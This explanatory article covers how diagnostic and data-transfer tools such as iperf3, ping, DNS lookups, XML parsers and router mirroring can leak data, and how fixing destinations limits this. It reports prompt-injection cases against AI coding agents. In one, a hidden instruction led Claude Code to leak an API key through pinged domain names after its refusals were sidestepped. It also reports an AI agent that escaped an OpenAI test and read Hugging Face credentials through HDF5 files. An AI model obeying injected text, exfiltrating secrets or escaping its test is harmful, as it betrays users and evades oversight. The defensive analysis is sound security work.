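# How diagnostic and data-transfer tools can leak data, and how fixing their destinations prevents it

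## When does a tool that moves data become a way to leak it?

Many ordinary programs move data. Bandwidth testers send traffic across a network to measure its speed, backup programs copy files to a storage service, and many applications upload telemetry, such as measurements, logs and error reports about their own operation. A data-movement feature is any function of a tool that reads data and sends it somewhere, whatever its stated purpose. If the caller can choose both what the feature reads and where it sends the data, it can leak an organisation's secrets even though its code contains no error.

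A tool leaks data when it moves the data to a party who is not entitled to it, which is called exfiltration. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), an entry in the Open Source Security Foundation's glossary, takes its definition from the US standards institute NIST, the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues software weaknesses and attackers' methods, describes exfiltration as a set of techniques for stealing data from a network, often after compressing or encrypting it. Neither definition depends on the kind of tool, and a tool can rarely check whether the recipient is entitled to the data.

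The program iperf3, which measures the speed of a network connection, can also send private files to another machine. One copy runs as a server, and another runs as a client that connects to it and, by default, sends it data for ten seconds. Ordinarily the client generates random bytes and the server discards them. According to Debian's *iperf3* manual page of November 2025, however, the client accepts any host name or address as its server, and a separate option makes the sender read its data from a file the caller chooses. This option helps users find out whether the disk or the network is slowing down a file transfer. According to the manual, iperf3 is not a file transfer tool, because the received copy may differ from the original in length, attributes and sometimes content, but a copy of a key file with the wrong length can still contain the key.

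The same page describes a login scheme that lets a server's operator decide which clients may run a test, but the scheme does not limit which servers a client may contact. So a caller who can run iperf3 on a machine that holds secrets, and who controls a server elsewhere, can send a file out using the tool as documented. Nobody has fixed this because the file option is an intended feature, which the current manual still lists.

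### Five parts, and who sets them

A reviewer can describe any data-movement feature by its source, payload, destination, account and trigger. The source is the file, memory or record that the tool reads from. The payload is all the bytes that leave, including any in a name, an address or a header. The destination is the host, the path on that host and the account, which together determine who receives those bytes. An account, which some services call a tenant, is the customer identity under which a shared service stores data. It is part of the destination but is listed separately because two customers of one storage company can use the same host name, so a reviewer who checks only the host will miss the difference. The trigger is the event that makes the tool send, such as a typed command, a schedule or a crash.

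For each part, the reviewer should ask who sets it and when. Developers can set it at build time, when they make the program. An administrator can set it at deploy time, when installing and configuring the program. The caller can set it at run time, by choosing parameters when calling the program. The caller may be a human operator or an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools and filling in their parameters. The table compares iperf3 with an imaginary crash reporter whose developers fixed its address at build time.

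| Part | iperf3 sending a file | Crash reporter with a fixed address |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Any file the program can read; caller, run time | Memory of the crashed program; developer, build time |
| Payload | Contents of that file; caller, run time | Report in a set format; developer, build time, though its contents depend on the crash |
| Destination | Any host; caller, run time | One host and path; developer, build time |
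| Account | A user name, if the server demands one; caller, run time | The developer's own project; developer, build time |
| Trigger | A command; caller, run time | A crash, run time |

The caller appears in every row of the iperf3 column. That is normal for a diagnostic tool, since an engineer testing an unfamiliar link has to be able to name the far end. The crash reporter is riskier than it looks, because a program's memory may hold passwords when it fails. However, its caller has no parameter for sending them to a new destination.

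### The condition for a leak

A data-movement feature becomes a way to leak data when three things are true together:

1. Secret data can reach the payload.
2. The caller, or an attacker, influences the destination or what the tool sends.
3. Someone who is not entitled to the data can observe the result.

"Observe" is broader than "receive". It covers anyone who runs the destination, watches the traffic on its way there, or can open the storage folder where the data ends up.

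A ping is a small packet that one computer sends to another to see whether it answers. The caller can pick any host, and the host's owner sees the packet arrive, so the second and third conditions hold. If the packet contains only fixed filler, the first condition does not hold, and nothing leaks unless the choice of host depends on a secret. A caller who uses a secret to choose which of several hosts to ping puts part of that secret into the address, so the address counts as payload.

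A backup to the owner's own storage consists almost entirely of sensitive data, and an employee may be able to start it at will and choose the folders. It still isn't a leak, because only the owner can read the result. That depends on which account receives the backup. If the employee can enter a different customer's account in the same field, the data still goes to the same company, and often to the same host name, but the third condition now holds.

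Whether sending a log to an outside address counts as a leak depends on who sets the address and what the recipient is entitled to see. Suppose the log records customers' names. If an administrator fixed the address at deploy time, and the recipient is a monitoring company with a contract to handle such records, the upload is ordinary business. If the caller can set the address at run time, all three conditions hold, and the caller can use the upload to leak the names. If the address is fixed but the recipient has no right to the names, the tool discloses them by design, without anyone redirecting it. The remedy in that case is to take the names out of the log, because fixing the address more firmly would still send them to the wrong party.

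Researchers who study information flow have worked on a formal version of the second condition. Their traditional standard, noninterference, requires that two runs with the same public inputs end in the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs were. *NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) traces this standard to a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer. A program meant to disclose something secret cannot meet it, so *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) treats a weaker standard, robust declassification, as more suitable for such programs. Robust declassification permits some disclosure, provided that attackers influence neither whether the program discloses something nor what it discloses. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) expresses this as a requirement that two runs under different attacks produce the same disclosures.

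A designer can make that comparison without the mathematics, and for a tool that sends data, it should also include the recipient. The designer changes the caller's parameters and checks whether the content, timing or recipient of the transmission changes. With iperf3, all three change. With the crash reporter, the recipient stays the same, but an attacker who can make the program crash at a chosen moment still has some control over when the reporter sends data and what is in memory.

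OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar position from practice. In its analysis, an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as transmitting information to a third party. ("Source" here means the attacker's way in, whereas in the five-part description it means the place the data comes from.) Removing either is enough to stop the attack, so a designer who controls only one of them can still prevent it.

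### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The best-known account of harm from letting a caller choose where output goes involves diagnostic output. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language, and wrote them to a file in SYSX whose name the developers had built into the program. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler permission to write files in its home directory.

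The company's billing file was in SYSX too. A user learned its name and gave it as the name of the debugging file. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system let it write debugging output over the billing records.

The compiler's developers fixed the destination of its statistics at build time, and that output did no harm, but the caller set the destination of its debugging output at run time. The licence that staff granted at deploy time for the statistics covered both outputs, and the compiler had no way to specify which of its two authorities to use for a given write. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that is led to use its own authority for a caller who lacks it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) attributes the confusion to programs conflating the authority to act with the naming of what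 to act on.

Hardy considered the obvious checks and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the SYSX directory, but that name didn't exist when the compiler was written, and some people had legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one was added. The rules for opening a file on that system eventually needed fourteen logical operators.

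Hardy's diagnosis should worry anyone who reviews tools, because a review at build time would have passed the debugging code. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and grant the right to use it.

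His compiler damaged data, but a confused deputy can also leak it, because the deputy can read a file or reach a network that the caller cannot. MITRE's *CWE-441*, the entry for the confused deputy in its catalogue of weaknesses, gives a hardware example. A chip's access controls stop its least trusted code from reading registers that hold design secrets. The chip also has a direct memory access controller, which copies data from one place to another, and the same code can program it to copy those registers into memory the code can read. The copy succeeds because the controller makes the request under its own identity. The untrusted code sets both the source and the destination. MITRE's fix is for the intermediary to pass on the identity of whoever started the request, so that the access control can refuse it.

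Not every leak through a tool involves a confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the term by four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the request causes the deputy to use the privilege. An employee who runs iperf3 under a personal login, on a file they may already read, doesn't meet the first condition unless a firewall lets iperf3 connect out but blocks the employee's other programs. Without such a firewall, the employee is misusing access that the organisation granted. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because passing on the caller's identity stops a confused deputy but does nothing about an insider. A fixed destination helps with both. MITRE acknowledges that the confused deputy could be considered a fundamental aspect of most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker, so the label is too broad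 to guide a design unless the designer also asks who chooses each of the tool's settings.

### Two ways for an outsider to set the parameters

In Hardy's story, the caller caused the harm, but an attacker often has no access to the tool and has to work through something that does.

Server-side request forgery means making a server fetch an address of the attacker's choosing with the server's own network access. Many web applications retrieve whatever is at an address the user supplies, for instance to load a picture. According to MITRE's *CWE-918*, the weakness arises when the server does not sufficiently ensure that the request goes to the expected destination. MITRE classes it as a confused deputy problem. The attacker borrows the server's position inside the network and can have it request internal administration pages or other services that a firewall hides from outsiders. If the application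 then shows the attacker the response, data leaks from the chosen address to the attacker's browser. An unrestricted address parameter can therefore be dangerous whether it sets the source or the destination of a transfer. Where the legitimate addresses are known in advance, MITRE recommends restricting requests to a list of them. A list of the outside addresses that a program or machine may contact is called an egress allowlist.

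Prompt injection, the equivalent for AI agents, is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve it. The developer has combined instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt and relied on a boundary between them that the model does not enforce. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and has no separate category for data.

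For this reason David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies. He argues that a designer can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and impact of this kind. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists further differences from the operating-system case. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, and the authority behind a call is spread over people, services and other agents. The hostile request also arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas Hardy's user had to type it as a parameter. In terms of the leak condition, prompt injection separates the caller from the attacker, because the agent sets the parameters in good faith but the attacker has chosen them.

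### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it "cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller". He described a customer who gives data to a service owned by someone else. If the service does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong output as evidence for a complaint, but if it passes the data to its owner, there will generally be no sign that anything has happened. Similarly, when a bandwidth test sends a file, the operator sees only a speed measurement.

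Lampson listed the leaks he could think of and sorted them into three categories. Storage channels are places kept by the operating system where the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a file in the owner's directory. He included file locks, since a program can signal one bit value by holding a file open and the other by closing it. Legitimate channels are outputs the service has to produce to do business. Covert channels are effects not intended for communication, such as a program's load on the machine, which another program can measure by how much the system slows down.

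Lampson's example of a legitimate channel is the bill for a service. The service's owner must receive a copy, and the service can encode the customer's data in the amounts. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but getting to zero would take more far-reaching measures. Bandwidth tests, backups and log uploads resemble the bill because an administrator can't block them without stopping the tool from doing its job.

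Complete isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. His main rule for legitimate and covert channels, which he called masking, was that a program must let its caller determine everything that goes into them. For example, the customer would work out the bill, as with a purchase order, and the service could refuse the job if the figure was wrong. Lampson assumed that the caller owned the data and distrusted the program. With iperf3, the program can be trusted but the caller may not be, so giving the caller more control over the channel makes leaking easier. The rule is better read as giving control to whoever is entitled to the data, and for a company's files that is seldom the person or agent running the tool.

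### Counting what a call can carry

For customers who could tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested a less demanding option, limiting the capacity of the covert channels. The capacity of a tool's ordinary parameters can be limited in the same way. If an observer can distinguish N different forms of a call, one call carries at most log₂ N bits. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that, in general, the information a program leaks cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of its possible outputs.

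Suppose a speed test lets the caller pick one of eight servers and nothing else. A person who can see which server the caller picked learns at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per call. If the caller can also choose between a short and a long test, there are 16 possible calls, and the limit rises to 4 bits. A 128-bit encryption key would then take at least 32 calls to leak. If the caller can instead attach a file of 1,000 bytes, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible files, so the limit is 8,000 bits and the whole key fits into one call.

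N counts only the forms of a call that the observer can distinguish. If the tool's owner runs all eight servers and no outsider can see the traffic, every call looks the same to an outsider, so N is 1 and log₂ N is zero. It is also easy to count too few forms, because making no call is a form if someone is waiting for one, and so is calling at a particular minute. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) counts this way for AI agents on the web, with log₂ k bits for a choice among k addresses and one bit for whether a request comes at all.

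The figure is an upper limit, and the actual leak may be far smaller. A password check answers yes or no, so it can reveal at most one bit. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that one guess at a random 64-bit password leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be no. A designer should normally use the upper limit anyway, since a caller who wants to send a secret will choose the forms that carry the most information.

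How much a function leaks can depend on the attacker's own input. In an example from Blackwell and colleagues, a small function takes a secret number and a public one, which the attacker supplies. If the public number is a multiple of four, the function returns the remainder of the secret after division by four. That remainder has four possible values, so it reveals up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For any other public number, the function returns the remainder of the public number instead, which reveals nothing about the secret.

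## How can a network test carry a file or a secret?

A bandwidth test measures the speed of a connection by sending data through it and timing the transfer. In iperf3, according to Debian's copy of its manual, the client first opens a control connection to the server for the test's settings, start and stop signals, and results. It then opens a separate connection and, unless the caller sets a limit, sends filler data as fast as the network accepts it. Once a second, each side prints the amount of data transferred and the average rate. If 125 million bytes pass in one second, the rate is 1 gigabit per second (1 Gbit/s), since a byte has eight bits.

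A network test calculates speed from how many bytes were sent and how long they took to send, whatever the bytes contain. A private file can therefore replace the filler data without noticeably changing the reported speed, as long as the disk supplies the file quickly enough.

### Replacing the filler with a file

The file option in iperf3 makes this swap when sending, and writes the incoming data to a file when receiving. To check the storage, an engineer runs one test with filler and another with a file, and compares the speeds. Most tests don't need the option. ESnet, the US research network that maintains the program, says in *Invoking iperf3* that the default settings are meant to show how a typical well-designed application would perform.

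The manual warns that the option "does not turn iperf3 into a file transfer tool" because the copy may be flawed, but the file's contents can still leak. If a copy arrives damaged, a thief can run the test again and compare the two. The warning might also lead an administrator to conclude wrongly that the organisation's rules on file transfers needn't cover iperf3.

A monitor that inspects the traffic can't tell an ordinary test from the theft of an encrypted archive, because iperf3's default filler is random and a well-encrypted file also looks random. One iperf3 option replaces the random bytes with a repeating run of digits, for testing equipment that compresses traffic. A monitor could detect any departure from that pattern, but the caller decides whether to use the option.

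A server's operator can set the program to abort tests above a chosen rate and to reject tests that would run too long. The rate limit is off by default. These limits don't protect the owner of the client machine if an attacker runs the server, because the attacker controls the settings. The file option doesn't work in tests over UDP, a protocol that sends packets without checking that they arrive, but the caller can use TCP, which is the default.

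The caller can also reverse a test, so that the server sends and the client receives. An insider could start an iperf3 server with the file option, and an accomplice could connect from outside and collect the data. A firewall that blocks only outgoing connections may miss this transfer because the connection comes from outside.

Removing the file option would greatly reduce the leak but not close it. The caller can still set the number of bytes to send, and whoever runs the server sees that number. If the caller picks one of about a million values, each choice carries log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits, so seven tests could send a 128-bit key. A redesigned tester therefore has to fix the destination as well as the filler.

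### The same feature in older tools

Earlier testers had similar features, and for one of them, ttcp, moving files was a normal use. The program is old enough that its manual mentions limits in 4.2BSD, a version of Unix from 1983. By default it sends whatever data the user gives it, and it generates filler only on request. ManKier's *ttcp*, a copy of that manual, recommends the program as a "network pipe" for moving whole directories when routing problems or something else prevents the usual methods from working, and explains how to relay the data through additional machines. The source code in Debian's *ttcp.c-brl* (2001) has the same default and a receiving option meant for tar, which packs directories into a single archive.

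A third tester, netperf, can load a file into its sending buffers before a test begins. According to Arch Linux's *netperf(1)*, this is meant to avoid easily compressed data, which could make a link that compresses traffic look faster than it is. The manual suggests using its own text, since every system with netperf should have it. That text is harmless to send, but the caller can name a different file. Because netperf fills its buffers in advance, a test may carry only part of a large file, but a key file is small. The caller can also run a test without netperf's usual server at the other end, so a defender can't assume the recipient is running netperf.

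Real file contents can be useful in network testing because some faults appear only with particular data, such as long runs of zeros. The Linux manual page *ping(8)* recommends looking for a file that fails to transfer or transfers unusually slowly, then searching it for repeated patterns. The user can test a suspect pattern by putting up to 16 bytes of it into each ping. A 128-bit encryption key, which is a common size, is also 16 bytes long and so fits into one packet.

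The caller can also choose the size of a ping packet. The manual gives a maximum of 65,507 data bytes over IPv4, the older and still common version of the internet's addressing system, though most systems set a lower limit. In principle, the size alone can carry almost 16 bits of information, even if every byte in the packet is fixed filler.

These options aren't vulnerabilities in the usual sense, so no fix exists. An organisation that doesn't need an option can remove the tool or give callers a version without that option.

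### A name lookup is a message

Before a program can contact a machine by name, it has to find the machine's numerical address. It sends the name to a resolver, a server that usually belongs to the organisation or its internet provider. If the resolver doesn't already have the answer, it sends the name to the server responsible for the domain. Whoever owns the domain can run that server and record every name it receives.

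A DNS lookup can leak a secret in the name being looked up. Suppose an attacker owns a domain and runs its name server. A caller puts the secret in front of the domain's name, as if it were the name of a machine there, and looks up the result. The resolver has no stored answer for this name, so it forwards the query to the attacker's server, which logs the secret. This works whether or not the name exists, and whatever the server replies.

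A lookup can carry data out even when the caller's machine has no direct connection to the internet, because the resolver contacts the outside servers. A firewall may block the ping the caller asked for, but the lookup has already happened by then. Encrypting the query between the caller and the resolver hides it from people watching that part of the network, but the domain's owner still receives it. In the five-part description, the payload is inside the destination, so a reviewer who looks for an attached file or message body will find nothing.

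### Claude Code and the approved commands

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes software on a developer's machine, where it can read files and run commands. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that an attacker could make it leak secrets through name lookups without the developer's approval. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-55284 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and Rehberger describes how he found it in *Claude Code*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

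Claude Code could read any file in the current project without asking. It normally asked before running a command, but Rehberger noticed that it ran one harmless command without approval. He searched the program's code for that command's name and found a list of commands that needed no approval. He then asked Claude Code to look for ways to abuse the list, and it picked out ping, nslookup, host and dig. The last three are tools for looking up domain names, and ping also looks up a domain name when given one.

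For his demonstration, Rehberger hid an instruction in a source code file. When Claude Code analysed the file, it followed the instruction, took an API key (a password one program uses to identify itself to another) from the project's settings, and placed the key in front of a domain he controlled. It then pinged the resulting name, and the lookup delivered the key to his server. He used a similar method to leak environment variables, which are settings a running program holds in memory, often including passwords.

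The model's refusals gave little protection. It refused Rehberger's first, direct attempts, but he succeeded after disguising which file he wanted. It also refused to contact domains well known for security testing, but accepted an ordinary domain of his. The model seems to have reacted to how suspicious a request looked. The list of approved commands did not restrict the name in the request, so once the model agreed, nothing else blocked it.

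Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic reported it fixed on 6 June. The fix is in version 1.0.4. *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, published on 15 August in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Anthropic has since forced every version before 1.0.24 to update, so current users are not affected.

The vulnerability has two severity scores out of 10 because the sources use different versions of the scale. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) gives 7.1 under version 4.0, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) gives 7.5 under version 3.1. Both scores count as high. Both sources also rate the effect on confidentiality as high and find no effect on the integrity of the data or the availability of the system. The victim has little reason to notice the attack because the data stays unchanged and the system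 keeps working.

That may also explain how the four commands got on the list. A ping changes nothing on the machine that sends it, and someone compiling a list of safe commands could easily check only for that. They also need to consider what each command sends, and to whom. Rehberger proposed taking the four commands off the list, so that a person would have to approve each use. This stops the commands from sending data without approval, but it relies on the developer to notice a key inside a long name. The fix also covers only one product, and lookups can still carry data out of any sandbox that blocks web traffic but resolves names.

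### Copying live traffic

Some diagnostic features in network equipment copy data while it is moving, so the data doesn't have to be in a file beforehand. With packet capture, a router records passing traffic in a file, which an operator can then send elsewhere. With traffic mirroring, the router immediately sends a copy of passing traffic to another port or a distant machine. Engineers use both to find faults and detect intrusions. The operator chooses which traffic to copy and where the copy goes, and the traffic usually belongs to other people.

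*People’s Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Exploit Network Providers and Devices* (2022), a warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes the clearest documented case of misuse. Intruders broke into telecommunications companies and network service providers, found a server that checks logins, and copied user and administrator passwords from its database. They used these passwords to log in to Cisco and Juniper routers, save each router's configuration and send it to their own machines.

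The intruders then returned, knowing the network better. On a Juniper router they set up a tunnel to an address they controlled. A tunnel wraps packets inside other packets so that they can cross a network to a chosen endpoint. Finally, they turned on mirroring, so that the router copied all traffic to an internal interface and forwarded the copy through the tunnel. Each step used the router's ordinary configuration commands. Afterwards the intruders often edited or deleted the local logs.

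*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a second warning from NSA, CISA, FBI and partners, shows that the intruders again used mirroring and tunnels. The activity dates back to at least 2021 and partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. The warning draws on investigations in several countries through July 2025, according to CISA (2025).

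In one case, intruders used a router's built-in packet capture to record administrators' login traffic to network equipment. They saved the recording on the router, ready to copy to an outside address with a standard file transfer command. The login traffic was encrypted, but in at least one instance the router's configuration held the key in a form that anyone can reverse, so an intruder with both the recording and the configuration could have decrypted the passwords later. Defenders stopped this group before it could go further.

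The intruders also had a simpler method. They changed the login server's address in a router's settings to one of their own. That address looks like routine configuration, but changing it could make the router send administrators' login attempts, including passwords, straight to the intruders.

These cases are strong evidence that capable attackers use diagnostic features to steal data, but weaker evidence about how to prevent it. The intruders already had administrator rights. Fixing the destination address at deployment protects against an ordinary caller, but an intruder who can reconfigure the device can change the address. The agencies recommend patching the known flaws that let the intruders in. Mirroring and capture remain in the equipment because engineers need them.

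In their 2025 warning, NSA, CISA, the FBI and partners recommend monitoring those features, with an alert and a record of the user responsible whenever anyone starts a packet capture or defines a mirroring session. They also suggest comparing each device's configuration with the last authorised version and looking for file transfers from network devices to unapproved addresses. Logs that stay on the router are weak evidence because the intruders cleared logs and sometimes stopped the router from sending them to a central server.

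### What a rate limit can stop

A common response to all these leaks is to limit how much a tool can send. Whether that helps depends on the size of the secret. This is easiest to see with name lookups, because there is a fixed limit on how much data each message can carry.

The standard for internet names limits an encoded name to 255 bytes. Raymond (2012) explains in *What is the real maximum length of a DNS name?* that the encoding replaces each dot with a byte that gives the length of the next part, and adds two more bytes. A written name can therefore have at most 253 characters, with no more than 63 between dots. The attacker's domain and the dots take up some of these, leaving about 200 for data.

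Internet names conventionally use letters, digits and hyphens and are not case-sensitive, so each character has 37 possible values. A simple encoding uses 32 of them, which gives log₂ 32 = 5 bits per character. One lookup can then carry 200 characters × 5 bits = 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. A 40-byte key needs 64 characters, which is one too many for a single part between dots but fits easily into one name. A 1 MB file needs 1,000,000 ÷ 125 = 8,000 lookups.

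A bandwidth test has no such limit. At 1 Gbit/s it moves 1 GB in about 8 seconds, and iperf3's default ten-second test could carry 1.25 GB. The table compares the two routes, excluding connection setup time. The middle column uses 1 Mbit/s, iperf3's default rate for UDP tests, but a TCP test capped at that rate would take the same time.

| Data | One lookup per second | Bandwidth test at 1 Mbit/s | Bandwidth test at 1 Gbit/s |
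|---|---|---|---|
| 40-byte key | 1 lookup | 0.32 milliseconds | 0.32 microseconds |
| 1 MB file | 2 hours 13 minutes | 8 seconds | 8 milliseconds |
| 1 GB archive | 93 days | 2 hours 13 minutes | 8 seconds |

A rate limit helps against the theft of large files. If an administrator allows one lookup per minute, sending the 1 MB file takes more than five days and produces thousands of long, unusual names under one domain, which a defender could notice. The limit doesn't delay the key, because the first lookup contains all of it. Limiting name length helps only a little. With ten characters for data, each lookup carries 50 bits, so the key needs seven lookups.

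The limit should therefore be low enough to protect the smallest secret worth stealing. For a 40-byte key, that means allowing no lookups of names that the caller can freely compose under a domain someone else controls. A per-minute limit on lookups can't protect the key, however low it is.

A low speed limit also defeats the purpose of a bandwidth test, which has to fill a link to measure it. A test that never exceeds 1 Mbit/s can't show whether a 1 Gbit/s link is working properly. Even at 1 Mbit/s, a 1 MB file leaves in 8 seconds. Alarms based on volume are also unreliable where heavy traffic is normal, and NSA, CISA, FBI and partners found that intruders hid their transfers among the traffic of busy network nodes.

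Leaking a small secret can also expose large files that a limit on lookups would otherwise protect. If the 40-byte key opens the organisation's cloud storage, a thief who obtains it through one lookup can download the 1 GB archive directly from the storage company, where the limit doesn't apply.

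## How do file reads and exports become leaks?

A program that reads a file and shows it to the person who requested it leaks nothing if that person could already open the file. The same program can leak data when its output can reach someone who could not. Another tool may be able to send the output elsewhere, or the program may run on a server and return the result to a caller who has fewer rights than the server.

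Reviewers who check one tool at a time can miss the danger of combining them. Suppose an AI agent has one tool that reads any file on a laptop and another that posts text to a public web page. The first tool doesn't send data anywhere, and the second posts only the text the agent gives it, but an agent with both can publish any file on the laptop. With ten tools that read and five that send, there are 50 pairs to consider, so it is simpler to assume that every sending tool can send anything the reading tools can open.

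An export function takes selected records and writes them to a file or a storage service. Unless the software restricts exports to registered storage, the caller may choose both the records and the location. The data can also leak after the export if the caller picks a folder that a web server publishes or a backup program copies to the cloud.

### Paths and links that lead out of a folder

Many tools have a parameter for the path (the name and location) of the file to read. Developers often try to confine this path to one folder. For instance, a log viewer may append the name the caller supplies to the path of its log folder. Two dots in a path mean the folder above, so a caller can put enough of them in the name to move out of the log folder and into another, a technique called path traversal.

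Deleting the dots is unreliable because callers can often write the same path in several ways. A better check works out the full path, then tests whether it lies inside the allowed folder. The test has to compare whole folder names. If it checks only that the path starts with the same characters, a caller confined to a folder named "logs" can also read one named "logs-private".

Links can defeat even a careful check of a file's name. A symbolic link is a file that holds the path of another file, and a program that opens the link normally gets the other file's contents. If an attacker can put a link in the log folder, the link's name passes the check but the viewer reads a file somewhere else. The attacker doesn't need an account on the machine, because archives and code repositories can contain links, and a tool that unpacks them may recreate those links.

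The viewer can follow any links before it checks the path, but an attacker may still swap the file for a link between the check and the read. Linux 5.6, released in 2020, added a way to prevent this. A program can tell the operating system to open a file only if every step of the path stays inside a given folder. This doesn't protect against hard links, which are extra names for the same file and contain no path to follow. It is safer to run the tool under an account that can't open the secrets, because the tool then can't read them through any path.

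### Files that name other files

A caller who can't set a path directly may be able to put one inside a file. Several formats let a file refer to other files or web addresses, and some programs load these automatically.

HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, lets a file keep part of its data in other files and refer to them by path. This is useful when one organisation controls all the files, but it also lets a stranger who supplies an HDF5 file choose which files the reading program opens. In July 2026 an AI agent that had escaped from an OpenAI security test used such files to read credentials from servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI datasets. An address allowlist had blocked the agent's attempts to fetch remote data but, as Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported, did not cover local file reads.

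The HDF5 feature worked as documented. According to Heber (2026), who directs The HDF Group, which maintains the format, Hugging Face fixed the problem by changing how its own software handles references to outside files, without changing the HDF5 library. Heber advises applications that accept untrusted files to reject external storage unless they need it, and to run the reading program with as few file permissions as possible. The same caution applies to HDF5's links to other files, its datasets assembled from several files, and the plugins it loads while running. A service that inspects files should report such references without opening them.

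### XML external entities

XML is a text format that labels data with tags. An author can declare a named piece of text, called an entity, and insert it anywhere in the document by giving its name. For an external entity, the declaration gives only the location of another file that contains the text. O'Reilly's *External text entities* explains that this suits text that is too large to keep in the declaration or that several documents share. For example, a company could keep one copy of a legal notice and insert it into every manual.

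The declaration goes in the document type definition (DTD), which sets out the document's structure and permitted elements. The location can be a file path or a web address. The parser, the program that reads the XML, fetches the text from that location and replaces the name with it. This is harmless if the same person wrote the document and owns the parser, but on a web server the author may be a stranger.

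Suppose an online shop accepts orders as XML and displays each customer's name. An attacker can use the feature to read a file on the server in four steps:

1. The attacker sends an order that declares an external entity and gives the path of a private file as its location.
2. The order uses the entity in the field for the customer's name.
3. The parser opens the private file with the server's permissions and inserts the contents.
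4. The shop displays the "name", and the attacker reads the file.

If the shop displays nothing, the attacker can make the parser send a private file to the attacker's server. The order makes the parser load further declarations from that server. These make it read the file, add the contents to a web address and request that address. The server records the request, including the file's contents. Salesforce's training material also describes leaks through DNS lookups.

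The shop's developer gave the caller one parameter, the order. The parser lets the caller use that order to set the source, the payload and the destination. A reviewer who looks only at the parameters of the shop's code will not see these choices.

The *XML External Entity Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, recommends disabling DTDs completely as the safest protection. Disabling them also stops attacks in which entities expand until the server runs out of memory. The shop loses little, since it can insert any shared text itself after parsing.

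Partial measures are easier to get wrong. For developers who can't disable DTDs, OWASP gives fallback settings for a common Java parser. Separate settings turn off external DTDs and each of two types of external entity, and turning off only one type of entity does not reliably protect the server. Filtering locations is also difficult, because the filter has to recognise private files, internal services and outside addresses in every form the parser accepts.

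The original XML standard (W3C, 1998) required validating parsers, which check a document against its DTD, to read every piece of the document, including external text. Other parsers needed to read only the main document. Completely disabling DTDs is stricter than not fetching external text, because the parser may then reject a harmless document merely for containing a DTD.

Whether a program is safe by default depends on its parser and the parser's version. OWASP reports that libxml2, a widely used parser, has disabled external entities by default since version 2.9, and several of Microsoft's .NET parsers have been protected since version 4.5.2. Most Java parsers leave external entities enabled by default.

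An application can be exposed even if its developers never meant it to accept XML, as happened recently with Apache Tika. Tika extracts text from almost any type of file, and SecurityWeek describes it as a core part of indexing and analysis tools. A PDF can contain a form written in XML, and Tika parsed these forms with external entities enabled. An attacker who uploaded such a PDF might read sensitive data or, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54988*, trigger requests to internal or outside servers.

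Version 3.2.2 fixes the flaw. The first notice named Tika's PDF module, where the attack enters, but the faulty code was in the core module. NVD's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail*, published in December 2025, warns that anyone who updated only the PDF module is still vulnerable.

### The editor that downloaded a schema

A program can leak data by fetching an address even if it ignores the reply. Many programs store their settings in JSON, a text format. A JSON file can name a schema, a separate file that describes the permitted settings and their values. According to Visual Studio Code's documentation, the editor uses schemas to suggest values and mark mistakes, and it can download them from the web.

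In 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk showed that an attacker could use schema downloads to steal data from code editors with AI agents. This was one of more than 30 flaws that Marzouk found over six months and collectively named IDEsaster (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack starts with a prompt injection that makes the agent read a private file. The agent then writes a JSON file with a schema address that points to the attacker's domain and contains the secret. When the editor requests the schema, the attacker's server records the secret.

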